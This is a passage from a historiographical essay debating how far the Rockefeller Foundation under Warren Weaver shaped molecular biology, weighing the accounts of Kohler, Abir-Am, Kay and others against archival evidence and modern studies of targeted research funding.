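In her rejoinder, Abir-Am concentrated on reductionism. She accepted that the Foundation had a philosophical bias, which she described as slightly old-fashioned positivism, but she accused Fuerst and Yoxen of wrongly assuming that it shaped how the officers carried out their funding policy. She argued that technology transfer was what mattered in practice, and offered further evidence that physicists had dominated it. She also rejected the idea that the Foundation's policy could by itself explain how biology became molecular, calling this "deterministic sociology". She was equally critical of histories in which reductionist ideas changed biology with no social or political setting.

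Her answer to Fuerst is good. Officers can hold a philosophy without applying it consistently, and Weaver's selections depended on many practical matters, including which fields had enough recruits and what the trustees would accept. Anyone who thinks reductionism decided the grants has to show that it influenced particular decisions.

Abir-Am answered the argument about problems less well. García Deister, who is on her side, points out that Abir-Am failed to deal with what Fuerst and Yoxen had said about them. A patron can frame problems in the way Yoxen described without anyone in its offices having a worked-out philosophy. Abir-Am even seems to have shared part of their view, since García Deister finds her agreeing that the Foundation backed individuals working on the "fundamental problems" of biology, as the Foundation and its scientific advisers defined them.

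Nor did she win over Olby, who was still disputing her account of colonisation six years later.

In a 1985 article in *History of Science*, she examined four influential accounts of where molecular biology came from, including one by Olby and one by Yoxen. She argued that scientists, particularly prizewinners and official advisers, were increasingly trying to settle the field's origins, heroes and ancestors, and she called the results myths of origin. Olby's chapter includes an example of the rivalry over those origins. Gunther Stent, a member of the Phage Group, claimed that the group was the chief root of the subject. John Kendrew, who worked on protein structure in Britain, replied that there were two roots, the second being British work on structure.

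How much credit the Foundation gets depends on where the story begins. The Foundation looks indispensable if the story begins with Weaver's use of the phrase "molecular biology" in 1938, but looks like one source of money among several if it begins with the Phage Group or with DNA. Abir-Am's argument is a good reason to distrust any account whose starting point depends on what later became famous, but it does not show which starting point is right.

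Her 2002 review in *Nature Reviews Molecular Cell Biology* brought the dispute to working biologists. CSPO cites it as a summary of the historical literature on two charges. The first is that the Foundation and Weaver have received too much credit for molecular biology. The second is that their policies concentrated power unfairly and used it unproductively, for example by failing to sustain promising lines of research. Histories of successful grants leave out the research that did not happen as a result. Choosing which scientists to fund may cause this kind of loss even when everyone who gets money is free to do as they like.

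### Gene regulation and the Foundation's "problems"

García Deister took up the question Abir-Am had left open. She divided the standard view into three claims, drawn partly from Kay's book: the Foundation was instrumental in the development of molecular biology, it was instrumental because it funded research on the fundamental problems of life, and gene regulation was one of those problems. Abir-Am had attacked only the first claim. García Deister thought historians would keep returning to it as long as the other two were accepted.

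Her test case is the operon model, which François Jacob and Jacques Monod published in 1961 at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a protein called a repressor keeps a group of genes for processing the sugar lactose switched off by binding near them. When lactose is present, it disables the repressor by binding to it, so the genes switch on and the cell makes the proteins that process lactose.

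Historians often present the operon model as the solution to one of biology's great problems. It would be an impressive success for the Foundation's policy if the Foundation had identified such problems in advance and paid scientists to solve them. García Deister argues that the problem did not exist in that form until the research was well under way. In the 1950s Monod was studying how bacteria begin to make an enzyme when they need it, while Jacob, on a different floor of the building and using a different species, was studying how a virus can lie dormant inside a bacterium. They kept meeting in the corridors and eventually saw that their results might be instances of the same thing. Jacob lectured on the comparison in 1958.

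Even then the question had no clear boundaries. At a 1961 conference on cellular regulation at Cold Spring Harbor, in New York, researchers discussed the control of genes together with the control of metabolism because they studied both with much the same techniques. Jacob and Monod could not yet tell conclusively whether the repressor acted on DNA or on something in the surrounding cell, so they published both versions that year. They settled on DNA by 1963. When Pauling asked the Foundation in 1945 for $6 million to spend over fifteen years on what he called the central problems of biology, his list of those problems did not include gene regulation.

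García Deister concludes that the Foundation organised its spending around technology transfer rather than predefined biological problems. She quotes the historian Jean-Paul Gaudillière, who describes the Foundation as a supplier of equipment to French biology, especially in the mid-1950s, when Monod became head of his department. French biologists wanted to free their research from medicine, but French institutions did not regard this as a priority. The biologists therefore valued American foundation money, which gave them some independence from their patrons at home.

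Like Kohler, García Deister puts a shared style of work ahead of particular problems. Her argument is a good objection to the idea that the officers had a list of great problems and paid for the answers. It is a weaker objection to Yoxen's claim about explanation, because the Foundation could encourage biologists to treat a molecular mechanism as the right kind of answer without foreseeing the operon, and Jacob and Monod provided such a mechanism.

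### How much can a few cases prove?

Much of this argument depends on individual cases, and García Deister's extension depends on one line of research in one institute, most of it carried out after governments had overtaken the Foundation. The operon is still enough to disprove the claim that the Foundation defined all of molecular biology's main problems in advance, because it is too important an exception to dismiss. But the Pasteur Institute had Foundation equipment, so the case is stronger evidence against the claim that the Foundation chose the problems than against the claim that it provided the means to study them. The case also doesn't show how common such exceptions were in the rest of the programme.

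Colonisation is a claim about what usually happened, so neither Kluyver's good relations with Ornstein nor a single project in which a physicist pushed a biologist aside would settle it. Historians would need to know who chose the question and who decided what counted as a result in a fair sample of joint projects. They would also need the applications that the Foundation refused. Astbury, Pauling and Jacob are well documented partly because their work mattered later, so they are probably a poor guide to the others the Foundation paid.

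Abir-Am's doubt that the Foundation deserves so much credit needs less evidence, because those who say the discipline depended on the Foundation's money bear the burden of proof. They have to explain what would have been missing without that money, and showing that it paid for a laboratory does not explain this. A few important advances that owed little to Weaver's programme are enough to weaken their case, though not to prove that the programme made no difference, which Abir-Am never claimed.

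## What did Lily Kay mean by a foundation shaping science?

Abir-Am thought the Foundation influenced biology mainly through the instruments it paid for. Kay examined why the Foundation's officers and trustees wanted a new biology at all. *The Molecular Vision of Life* covers the period from about 1930 to the discovery of DNA's structure, and it connects the biology Weaver funded with the kind of society his trustees wanted.

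Kay had worked in biochemistry and had studied viruses at the Salk Institute before she took her doctorate in the history of science. She also knew the earlier dispute. *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, a guide to archives that she wrote before her book, cites Kohler, Abir-Am and Yoxen in a single note on the Foundation. Her book begins with a chapter called "Social Control", on the Foundation's work in the human sciences from 1913 to 1933.

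### The science of man

The phrase "science of man" came from the Rockefeller Foundation itself. In its *Annual Report 1933*, Mason wrote that the Foundation had narrowed its work to subjects bearing on human behaviour, "with the aim of control through understanding". The medical and natural sciences would concentrate on mental health and the scientific basis for a "modern science of man". The social scientists would study the economy, international relations and community planning.

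Mason meant different kinds of control for different divisions. In a fuller statement, which CounterPunch's *the meaning of life* (2017) quotes from Kay's book, he assigned "the rationalization of social control" to the social sciences. Medicine and the natural sciences were to study what lay beneath "personal understanding and personal control". So "social control", the phrase that most offended Kay's critics, strictly described the job of the social sciences division, not Weaver's. Weaver's part was closer to self-control, in the sense that people who understood their own bodies and minds might manage their lives more sensibly. Kay treats the two as one agenda, and Mason gave her grounds to do so by presenting both as parts of a single problem of human behaviour.

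Weaver's chapter of the same annual report is more startling. He wrote that science had learned to control inanimate forces but had made less progress with living ones. He asked whether research could bring sex under "rational control", whether research on glands could lead to treatments for mental and physical disorders, and whether geneticists could hope "to breed in the future superior men". On the next page he wrote that man had perhaps no higher responsibility than to understand evolution and consciously control it.

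Those last two hopes are eugenic. Eugenics was a movement to improve human populations by controlling who had children, and Kay wrote that its goals "played a significant role" in the design of the molecular biology programme. That sentence is among the long extracts in Robert Sinsheimer's *Caltech's Visions?* (1993), the hostile review that accused Kay of alleging a conspiracy. Weaver's own words make it hard to deny that eugenic hopes were part of the public case for his programme. Whether they affected his choice of grants is less clear. The annual report lists these appropriations for "vital processes" in 1933:

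| Recipient | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, Committee for Research in Problems of Sex | Biology and physiology of sex | $65,000 |
| Caltech | Biology, under Thomas Hunt Morgan | $50,000 |
| University of Chicago | Biology | $50,000 |
| Small research grants | Various | $15,000 |
| Roscoe B. Jackson Memorial Laboratory | Genetics of mammals | $11,000 |
| Caltech | Chemistry, under Linus Pauling | $10,000 |
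| National Research Council, Committee on Effects of Radiation on Living Organisms | Survey of rays that cells were thought to emit | $10,000 |

The sex committee, which received nearly a third of the money, fits Mason's science of man best. It had aided research in more than sixty laboratories over twelve years, mostly on animals, and now planned to study human sexual behaviour. The genetics grants fit the eugenic question less well, because none of the listed projects concerned the breeding of people. The Jackson laboratory bred mice and needed emergency help because its donors in Michigan had trouble with their banks. Sewall Wright was studying heredity in guinea pigs at Chicago.

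The list of laboratories is weak evidence for Kay's claim about eugenics, because a patron who wanted good genetics for any other reason might have chosen the same ones. A committed eugenicist could still argue that research on animals had to come first. Weaver's chapter says this about sex research, where the early work was meant to "pave the way for that on man".

It is better evidence that an agenda decided which fields got money. Weaver wrote that the Foundation had once looked mainly for outstanding people and institutions, but that its interest in particular fields now mattered most. He would not support projects merely because they were "outstandingly good". He cut the money for earth sciences that year because he considered biology more urgent.

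Kohler had written in 1976 that Weaver's role drew on "an idealistic vision of a well-managed society", which was also common in national politics. He mentioned this vision as background, while Kay used it to help explain which biology the Foundation chose.

### Why Caltech suited the Foundation

Kay argued that an idea held by trustees in New York could affect laboratory work in Pasadena because the people in charge in both places already thought alike. At Caltech, these were Robert Millikan, the physicist who led the institute; the chemist Arthur Noyes; and Morgan, who ran the biology division. Like the Foundation's officers, they valued expertise, large cooperative projects and technical solutions.

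Kay argued that the Foundation's officers hoped for a society managed with the help of scientific knowledge. They therefore favoured biology that explained an organism by its smallest parts, because someone who knows how the parts work may be able to alter the whole. Caltech's scientists wanted to explain life in this way for their own reasons. The Foundation's money let them hire staff and buy equipment, their results encouraged the officers, and the officers gave them more money. Kay called this match between the officers' aims and the scientists' "a cognitive and social resonance". In her account, Weaver could influence biology a great deal without ever telling a scientist what to do.

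The blog post *Lily E Kay & Rockefeller Foundation* (2023) reproduces the book's section headings, which include "Knowledge and Cultural Hegemony" for the Foundation and "Engineering and Consensus" for Caltech. Hegemony, in the sense historians took from Marxist theory, is leadership that works mostly by consent, because others have come to see the leading group's outlook as common sense.

Kay's account relies on selection and framing. She wrote that the rise of molecular biology "represented the selection and promotion of a particular kind of science". A foundation could do this without redirecting anyone, since a scientist who already shares the patron's outlook has no need to change topic. Even the publisher seems to have been unsure how much planning the book alleged. One version of the publisher's description says that scientists and patrons worked towards a "shared" vision of science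 and society, and another calls the vision "preconceived". "Shared" fits what Kay later said about her argument much better.

The timing at Caltech supports part of this. According to her earlier guide, Caltech planned its biology division in the late 1920s and modelled it on the Rockefeller Institute. Weaver did not become director until 1932, so he can't have given Caltech its taste for this kind of research. Simon Flexner, who ran the Institute, later attacked Weaver's programme.

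Kay also thought the match held back other research. She wrote that important problems, including how cells become different from one another, how organs form and how species arise, had "remained unsolved for decades". Sinsheimer replied that these fields were now advancing quickly, thanks to molecular biology. Both could be right, since a field can lack money in the 1940s and still benefit from its rivals' results fifty years later. But Morgan's 1933 grant fits Kay's argument poorly. Part of it was for new staff to study what happens between the genes in a fertilised egg and the finished organism, and members of his division were already studying the physics and chemistry of embryos at a marine station. Weaver kept his support for experimental embryology small, but at Caltech he was paying for work on one of the problems that Kay said had suffered.

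### Linus Pauling and haemoglobin

Pauling's case tests the argument well because he began as a physical chemist but was working on the molecules of living things by the end of the 1930s. Kay's chapter on those years is called "Convergence of Goals" and includes a section called "Vital Processes: Pauling and Weaver".

The annual report for 1933 shows Pauling partway through his move from physics and chemistry to biology. It records a payment of $20,000 to Caltech for physics and chemistry under an old appropriation, and a new grant of $10,000 for Pauling's research in the year from July 1934. Weaver listed the new grant under "vital processes", although most of his description concerns physics. Pauling was using X-rays to study crystals and beams of electrons to study gases, and he was applying quantum mechanics to complicated molecules. Weaver then wrote that the work was far enough along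 to study chlorophyll, which absorbs light in plants, and haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in blood.

This shows that Weaver had a biological reason for funding a structural chemist and that he described the biology as the next step in Pauling's own research, but not who first suggested haemoglobin. Even if Weaver had pressed Pauling to study it, he would have had good reason to describe the grant this way, because the Foundation did not want a reputation for dictating to scientists. Only letters or drafts from before the award could show whose idea it was.

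The evidence about social purposes is weaker. Kay quotes Millikan, who predicted that with the Foundation's help Caltech could "scarcely fail to win the race for human betterment". She notes that "human betterment" had a eugenic meaning in the 1930s, and that the *New York Times* reported the Rockefeller gift as aimed at "the biological improvement of the race". But Millikan was raising money, and a newspaper's description of a gift is poor evidence of what the recipients intended.

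Kay granted that no written record from the 1930s showed that either the Foundation's social goals or the Human Betterment Foundation's eugenic campaign had directly motivated Pauling. But she added that his interest in applying biochemistry to human beings was well documented. She illustrated his later views by quoting a December 1958 television broadcast in which he said that society would have to "purify the pool of human germ plasm" so that fewer children would be born with serious defects.

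The broadcast is uncomfortable to read, but it came a quarter of a century after the grant. Pauling's research on haemoglobin did eventually lead him to human heredity, when his work on sickle cell anaemia gave the first molecular explanation of a genetic disease, but he could not have known in 1933 that it would. The documents are therefore good evidence that Pauling and Weaver wanted the same science, but poor evidence that they wanted it for the same social reasons.

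### The argument with Sinsheimer

Sinsheimer reviewed Kay's book in the spring 1993 issue of *Engineering & Science*, Caltech's magazine. He had joined the faculty in 1957 and chaired the biology division for nine years. If Kay was right, he wrote, he had spent his career as "an unwitting pawn". He praised her scholarship and said that almost every chapter had at least fifty footnotes. But he thought the book described a hidden design, in which Mason and Weaver controlled the flow of money to achieve the social control of human behaviour.

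A few of Sinsheimer's complaints about Kay's tone are fair. When George Beadle, a Caltech geneticist, drew attention to forgotten work that anticipated his own, Kay wrote that he was "legitimating his own findings". That may be true, but crediting a predecessor is also the right thing to do. Sinsheimer had known Beadle, Pauling and Max Delbrück well, and he found the idea that anyone had manipulated them "close to ludicrous".

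He conceded more than his tone suggests. He thought the scientists and the Foundation had probably shared a vision of science, and he found it reasonable to suppose that the trustees wanted a world run on the principles that had made them successful, such as hard work and personal responsibility. But he did not accept that the scientists shared those social goals, or that their social outlook had decided who got the money.

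He offered another explanation for the growth of genetics. Once antibiotics and vaccines had brought infectious diseases under control, doctors paid more attention to the genetic diseases that remained. This may help explain why genetics attracted support after the war, but it cannot explain Weaver's grants of 1933, because antibiotics did not come into wide use until the 1940s.

Kay (1993) answered in the summer issue. She agreed that the plot Sinsheimer described would be ludicrous, and said that her introduction had warned against that reading. She wrote that the Foundation's trustees and officers had stated their interest in social control openly in their documents. The annual report supports her here, since the Foundation printed in it the hope of breeding "superior men".

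She also denied that the Foundation had manipulated anyone. Caltech's scientists, she wrote, had "used" the Foundation as much as it had used them, and as its advisers they often told the officers how to plan. The scientists and officers were "cut of the same cultural cloth", though they did not necessarily agree about every policy. She argued that people can cooperate without coercion, through compromises that may be explicit, tacit or unconscious, and that scientists had always worked within "bounded and negotiated autonomies". She called the result a "nuanced coproduction of scientific knowledge by patrons and researchers".

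Co-production in this sense is close to Kohler's partnership, in which scientists brought skill and ambition and foundation officers brought money and judgement. Kay thinks both also brought assumptions about how experts should manage society, and that these assumptions affected the biology.

Her letter is less consistent on determinism. Sinsheimer had accused her of "historical determinism", and she took it as praise, defining it as the view that certain forces shape historical processes. Few historians would disagree with that. Later she praised other historians for showing that institutions had "shaped (though not determined)" modern science. By accepting the label, she made it easy for Sinsheimer to keep attacking a stronger view than the one she held.

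He did so in the autumn issue of *Engineering & Science*. He noted that a conspiracy need not be secret, and referred Kay to the dictionary. He wrote that science develops in an orderly way that depends on the structure of nature and the talent of scientists. In his account, molecular approaches to biology became possible between the 1930s and the 1950s because researchers had new tools, including X-ray diffraction, isotopes, electron microscopes and ultracentrifuges, and politics had affected this only in "the most tangential sense". He blamed accounts like Kay's on "nonscientists who do not comprehend the processes of science", although Kay had worked in laboratories.

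Sinsheimer's best point is the one about tools. If scientists anywhere would have turned to molecules once they had the instruments, a historian can explain the turn without Mason's hopes or Millikan's speeches. But Weaver had helped to pay for several of those instruments, as Abir-Am stressed, so Sinsheimer's explanation still gives the patron a considerable role.

Weaver held a bit of both views. He wrote in 1933 that "the time is ripe" for bringing the methods of physics and chemistry into biology, and Sinsheimer would have agreed. But Weaver also said he looked for fields where the Foundation could stimulate development that would not otherwise happen "within a reasonable time". If he was right about molecular biology, it would have come anyway, but later.

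Sinsheimer was a witness as well as a critic, and he ended by saying that the period was still within living memory. But his own memories of Caltech's faculty began in 1957, and he had never known Morgan. He could say with some authority what Pauling and Beadle were like as colleagues, but he was in no better position than Kay to say why Weaver had chosen them in the 1930s.

The argument had meanwhile spread to *Science*, where Olby reviewed the book in June 1993. He set Caltech in a region undergoing industrialisation and "eugenic 'cleansing'", where it became "the spearhead of the movement in the West" for technical progress. *Biology at Caltech* (Sinsheimer and Horowitz 1993), a letter published in the journal in September, responded to that sentence. Norman Horowitz was another Caltech biologist. Olby's sentence has the same weakness as Kay's passage on human betterment. Many people in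 California did support eugenics, but that does not explain why a Caltech chemist chose to study one molecule and not another.

### What could count against a shared outlook?

Kay's idea of resonance fits very different findings almost equally well, so none of them gives it much support. If a historian found a letter in which Weaver told a chemist what to study, it would be evidence of the patron's power. If there were no such letter, Kay could say that the two men already agreed. If they quarrelled, she could say that they were negotiating the limits of the scientist's autonomy.

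Kay's explanation, that the Foundation favoured Caltech because the two shared an outlook, can still be tested if someone says in advance who shared that outlook and who did not. One test is to compare Caltech with the other places Weaver funded. His early grants also went to Niels Bohr and his colleagues in Copenhagen and to The Svedberg in Sweden, who were not part of Pasadena's culture. A common American background can't explain these grants. The obvious alternative is that the Scandinavians were excellent scientists with useful techniques, which was also true of Caltech's scientists. Kay could answer that faith in expert control was international. But if many scientists shared that faith, it does less to explain why the Foundation picked some of them over others.

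In 1937 Weaver handed over to Gregg the subjects closest to human behaviour, which had the clearest social use, and continued the chemistry without them. The field got its name a year later. This counts against the idea that hopes of social control held the programme together throughout the 1930s, but it leaves open Kay's more modest claim that such hopes helped to start the programme.

Kay's later work points to a different kind of answer. In the subtitle of *Rethinking Institutions* (1997), Kay described philanthropy as "an historiographic problem of knowledge and power". Her chapter *Biopower* (2001) cites this essay alongside the French philosopher Michel Foucault, and again alongside a study of his ideas about institutions. Foucault argued that power not only forbids things but also affects what people can know and which statements they take seriously, often through institutions such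 as clinics and prisons. "Biopower" was his name for power over the life of bodies and populations. Kay applied the term to Weaver's programme, which she still connected with social control.

On this view, Pauling's private motives matter much less. A foundation can pay for fellowships, laboratories and new posts, and the people who pass through them may come to find some questions natural and others old-fashioned, even if nobody intended that. This account would be a good reply to Sinsheimer's protest that "scientists don't think that way", because it does not depend on what any scientist thought.

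Historians can also test this idea. If the Foundation changed what biologists accepted as an explanation, the change should have come sooner or gone further in the departments it funded than in similar ones it did not. If biologists without Rockefeller money turned to molecules just as quickly, Sinsheimer's tools would be the better explanation. Kay's study of Caltech can't settle this, because Caltech was among the Foundation's largest beneficiaries and she did not compare it with a similar institute that lacked Rockefeller money.

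## How can steering be told apart from choosing good scientists?

Weaver's progress report to the trustees of 14 February 1934 can support either Kohler's account of the programme or Kay's. In the long extract Kohler prints, Weaver wrote that physics and chemistry had dominated the past fifty or a hundred years, and that one was tempted to blame them for a situation "that man has neither the wits to manage nor the nerves to endure". He saw hope in a new biology and a new psychology. He asked about using genetics to breed "superior men" and about the rational control of sex. The same questions appear in the Foundation's annual report for 1933, so he did not raise them only with the trustees. He also asked whether people could learn enough about their own vital processes to "rationalize human behavior".

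### One statement, two readings

Kohler interprets the statement in the context of the Depression. Critics blamed physical science for the industrial collapse, and some wanted a moratorium on research. Trustees wanted work with visible social relevance. The programme that Weaver shared with Gregg was called "psychobiology", and that label gave Weaver's new and vulnerable plans what Kohler calls "administrative shelter". Gregg took the projects closest to psychiatry, and Weaver took the sciences that needed more development before medicine could use them. Weaver could therefore pay for basic chemistry and genetics while truthfully telling the trustees that both belonged to a larger study of man.

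Weaver may still have sincerely believed in psychobiology, even if the belief was also convenient. Kohler says that Weaver presented it with "fervour", and that the overlap with Gregg was an unintended result of Mason's cuts to the first plan. Kay takes Weaver's language as a statement of the programme's purpose. The two historians differ over whether the Foundation would have paid for different science if nobody there had hoped to manage human behaviour.

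Kay's reading would be stronger if Weaver had used the same language where no trustee would see it, such as in his diary or in letters to his officers in Europe. A case in which he turned down good chemistry because it had no bearing on human beings would strengthen it more. Some evidence already supports her. Weaver's plan of autumn 1932 had a section on quantitative psychology, which Mason removed, and in January 1933 Weaver was arguing that control of inanimate forces had outrun control of living ones. He held these views before the trustees appointed their committee of appraisal, though he wrote the plan for Mason and had reason to please him too.

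Kohler's reading is more plausible if Weaver dropped the social purposes once he no longer needed them, and to some extent he did. Kohler writes that Fosdick's transfer of hormones, nutrition and sex research to Gregg in 1937 was "rather to [Weaver's] relief". A week after the trustees approved the change, Weaver was pressing Fosdick to add organic and physical chemistry to the programme. The following October he ranked the fields he most wanted experts to survey, with biochemistry first, genetics second and cell physiology third. If his main purpose had been the rational control of sex, he would have been sorry to lose sex research. But he kept genetics, which he had connected with "superior men", so the episode does not settle whether Kohler is right.

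Weaver's later description of his job doesn't settle the question either. Rockefeller Foundation's *Warren Weaver comes to the Foundation* quotes him as wanting to apply scientific tools, especially those of the physical sciences, "to the problems of living matter". The quotation doesn't mention human behaviour, which fits Kohler's account, but few people after the war would have wanted to recall a hope of breeding better human beings.

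Kohler's explanation fits the chemistry of the later 1930s better, but it also supports Kay's view more than it may seem to. Weaver needed his statement as protection only because the trustees wanted relevance, and Kohler thinks an attempt to support the physical sciences for their own sake would probably have failed in 1933 and 1934. So even if Weaver had believed none of his statement, the trustees' social hopes would still have helped biology get money that physics and earth science did not.

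### Real conflicts and differences of emphasis

| Historian | The Foundation's agenda | Effect on scientists | Credit for molecular biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler | To bring physical methods into biology, an aim that many scientists already held | New money went largely to people outside the established disciplines, who worked with officers as partners | Weaver changed several disciplines, above all biochemistry |
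| Abir-Am | Technology transfer, whatever the officers' philosophy | Physicists gained authority over biologists | Little, because the discipline formed later and from other causes |
| Kay | A "science of man" that would help experts to manage society | The Foundation favoured scientists who shared its outlook, and they produced the new biology together | A great deal, shared with the scientists |

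Kohler describes foundation officers and the scientists they paid as partners, while Abir-Am describes physicists as colonisers of biology. A physicist could be Weaver's partner and still push a biologist aside. Kohler's best evidence is that most of the biochemistry money went to outsiders and almost none to the older leaders of American biochemistry, which is also what one would expect if Abir-Am were right about colonisation. On this point they disagree mostly about whether to approve of what happened.

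Abir-Am and Kay disagree more seriously. Abir-Am denied that the officers' philosophy of science guided their grants, whereas Kay thought that the officers' picture of life and society helped decide which biology they chose. Letters and minutes about particular decisions could show that one of the two historians was wrong. Abir-Am and Kay also give the Foundation very different amounts of credit, partly because they define the subject differently. Kay's history stops at the structure of DNA in 1953, while the discipline that Abir-Am wanted to explain took shape in the 1960s. Kay could therefore be right that the Foundation influenced how biologists came to think, even if Abir-Am is right that it doesn't deserve credit for their departments and public money.

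Kohler and Kay agree that officers and scientists needed one another. They disagree about whether the ideal of a well-managed society was one of the reasons for Weaver's choices or only the background to them.

### How selection can look like redirection

None of the three accounts can rely on the fact alone that biology became more molecular while the Foundation was paying for molecular work. Suppose, for example, that a field has 100 researchers, half working on topic A and half on topic B. A patron funds 40 of the A researchers and 10 of the B researchers. Half of the unfunded researchers then leave the field.

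| | Topic A | Topic B | Total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Funded | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| Unfunded | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| Unfunded who leave | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% |
| Remaining | 45 | 30 | 75 | 60% |

Topic A's share has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, though nobody changed topic and fewer people work on A than before. Now suppose that 25 students join and split between the topics in the same proportions as the existing researchers, with 15 choosing A and 10 choosing B. The field again has 100 members, with 60 on A and 40 on B. The totals would be the same if ten researchers had switched from B to A, so a later historian who only counted the people working on each topic could not tell selection from redirection.

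The totals also don't show why the patron chose these researchers. The patron may have preferred topic A, or may have ignored topics, picked the fifty best researchers, and found that forty of them worked on A. The effect on the field is the same either way, but only a patron who preferred A would have turned down a better researcher on B. Anyone who claims that a foundation merely chose good scientists has to show that topic did not affect the choice.

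A project's field mattered in Weaver's programme. He looked for able people, but within fields he had already chosen, and he would not support a project merely because it was outstandingly good.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Whether a patron can also redirect scientists depends partly on how willing they are to change direction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) studied how far scientists would do so in exchange for money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research.

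Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves. But the agency also issues "requests for applications", its version of a request for proposals, each of which sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers combined 453 of these requests, from 2006 to 2009, with records of who applied and what each scientist had published before, so he could compare the scientists who applied with those who did not.

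He needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move. Myers, in *The Elasticity of Science*, took one from an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to judge whether two documents are about the same thing. For every topic *j* in a document *x*, the algorithm works out a weight:

w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

Here λ rises with the number of times the topic occurs in the document, and f is the topic's frequency in the whole literature. The similarity of documents *a* and *b* is the sum of w(j, a) × w(j, b) over all topics j. Two documents therefore get a high score when both often mention the same topics and those topics are rare elsewhere.

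Myers then treated the decision to apply as a trade-off. A call attracts a scientist more if it offers more money and has fewer competitors, and less if it is far from the scientist's earlier work. Comparing the strength of these influences shows how much money would offset a given distance. Distance mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity between a scientist's work and the call affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

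Scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to move one standard deviation in similarity away from their existing work. That is a fairly small change of subject. For a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers's examples of nearby projects include a dengue vaccine in monkeys and a DNA vaccine against a related animal form of HIV. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the abstract, in which Myers put the price at an extra $1 million a year and called the shift "a qualitatively small difference". *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a larger change, of 30 per cent, which is more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants.

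So most scientists who answer a targeted call were already working close to its subject, which looks like selection. But Myers also found that the grants redirected the winners somewhat. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

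These prices can't be applied directly to the 1930s. NIH staff told Myers that they often use such calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants, and scientists may have had good reasons to avoid those areas. Weaver, by contrast, usually chose fields that he thought were ready to advance. He also let many people keep their methods while they changed what they studied. Pauling could apply the X-ray methods that had made his name in the study of minerals to proteins, whereas a modern biologist who changes direction may have to buy new equipment and learn to use it. Myers's applicants were also established researchers. Students choosing a first topic have much less to abandon, so a patron may be able to influence them for less money.

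Studies of European funders have found that scientists do not change topics much or for long, but the studies differ on whether targeted funding has any effect. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions*, matched 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those who won grants on themes chosen by the funder changed topics more than comparable scientists who had proposed their own, but both groups tended to move back toward their earlier topics when the grants ended. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes*, on grants in Norway and Switzerland, found no clear evidence that targeted funding caused larger shifts than open funding. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had more distinctive subjects, but the same researchers' other papers showed much less change. A historian who read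 only the papers a patron paid for would therefore overestimate the patron's effect.

Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*, compared winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied to calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants moved towards the subject of the call more than non-applicants did, but rejected applicants moved about as much as funded ones. Perhaps scientists began the work in order to apply, much as Fosdick had predicted in 1934 that institutions would, and then continued without the grant. Or perhaps applicants were already moving that way. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated the two explanations. If the first is right, comparing winners with losers, as Myers did, misses any redirection that the call caused in both groups.

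### Two similar disputes

In the early 1980s, the sociologists Donald Fisher and Martin Bulmer had a version of this argument about the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, a Rockefeller fund that spent heavily on social science in the 1920s under the psychologist Beardsley Ruml. In a 1983 article in *Sociology*, Fisher argued that Rockefeller money helped to maintain a ruling group's hegemony. According to *Bulmer and the Historical Sensibility*, Bulmer thought the fund's aims were primarily scientific and that it wanted to improve research. But an officer can sincerely want better research and still favour the kind that suits his trustees. Bulmer himself writes, in *Some observations on the history of large philanthropic foundations*, that the large foundations, under their officers' influence, became major patrons of applied social science "for public policy purposes", which are hard to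 keep entirely apart from politics. Fisher's argument has a different problem, because a conservative result does not prove a conservative design. He needs evidence that social scientists would have asked other questions if their money had come from elsewhere.

Paul Forman and Daniel Kevles argued about a much larger patron, the American military. In a 1987 article on quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser, Forman argued that military money had turned American physics towards techniques and devices useful to national security, while physicists went on believing that they were following their own interests. Kevles objected in 1990 that Forman's argument assumed there was a true basic physics from which the money had drawn them away. That objection is fair to raise against any historian who complains of distortion without saying what was distorted. But a claim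 about steering requires a comparison, not an ideal physics, and these physicists' work could be compared with what they did before the war or with the work of physicists elsewhere who had less military money.

### Four tests

The need for a comparison suggests four things to look for in any patron's records and in the work of the scientists it paid.

**Who stated the agenda first?** If scientists were calling for a line of research before the patron announced it, the patron did not invent it. By this test, Weaver did not invent his programme. Kohler points to geneticists and chemists, and to physicists such as Bohr and Pascual Jordan, who were predicting around 1930 that quantum physics would transform biology. But scientists seldom all want the same thing, and a patron who adopts one group's agenda may strengthen that group against its rivals. Vocabulary is also useful evidence. If scientists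 begin to describe their problems in the patron's terms only after the patron has published them, they may have accepted a new framing, or they may only be using those terms to win grants.

The most direct check for redirection is to look at what the grantees were doing before the grant, and it can undercut a patron's claim of influence. In 1936 Weaver named Hevesy among the scientists whose work best showed the programme's deeper influence. But in 1923 Hevesy had already published a study of how plants take up radioactive lead, a decade before the Foundation paid him to use isotopes in physiology. The grant may have let him do far more of this work, and with better isotopes, but it did not give him the idea. Historians should compare everything a scientist published before and after the award and look for early drafts of the proposal. Otherwise they may mistake a change of wording for a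 change of research. Flexner suspected such rewording in projects that seemed to fit the Foundation's scheme too well.

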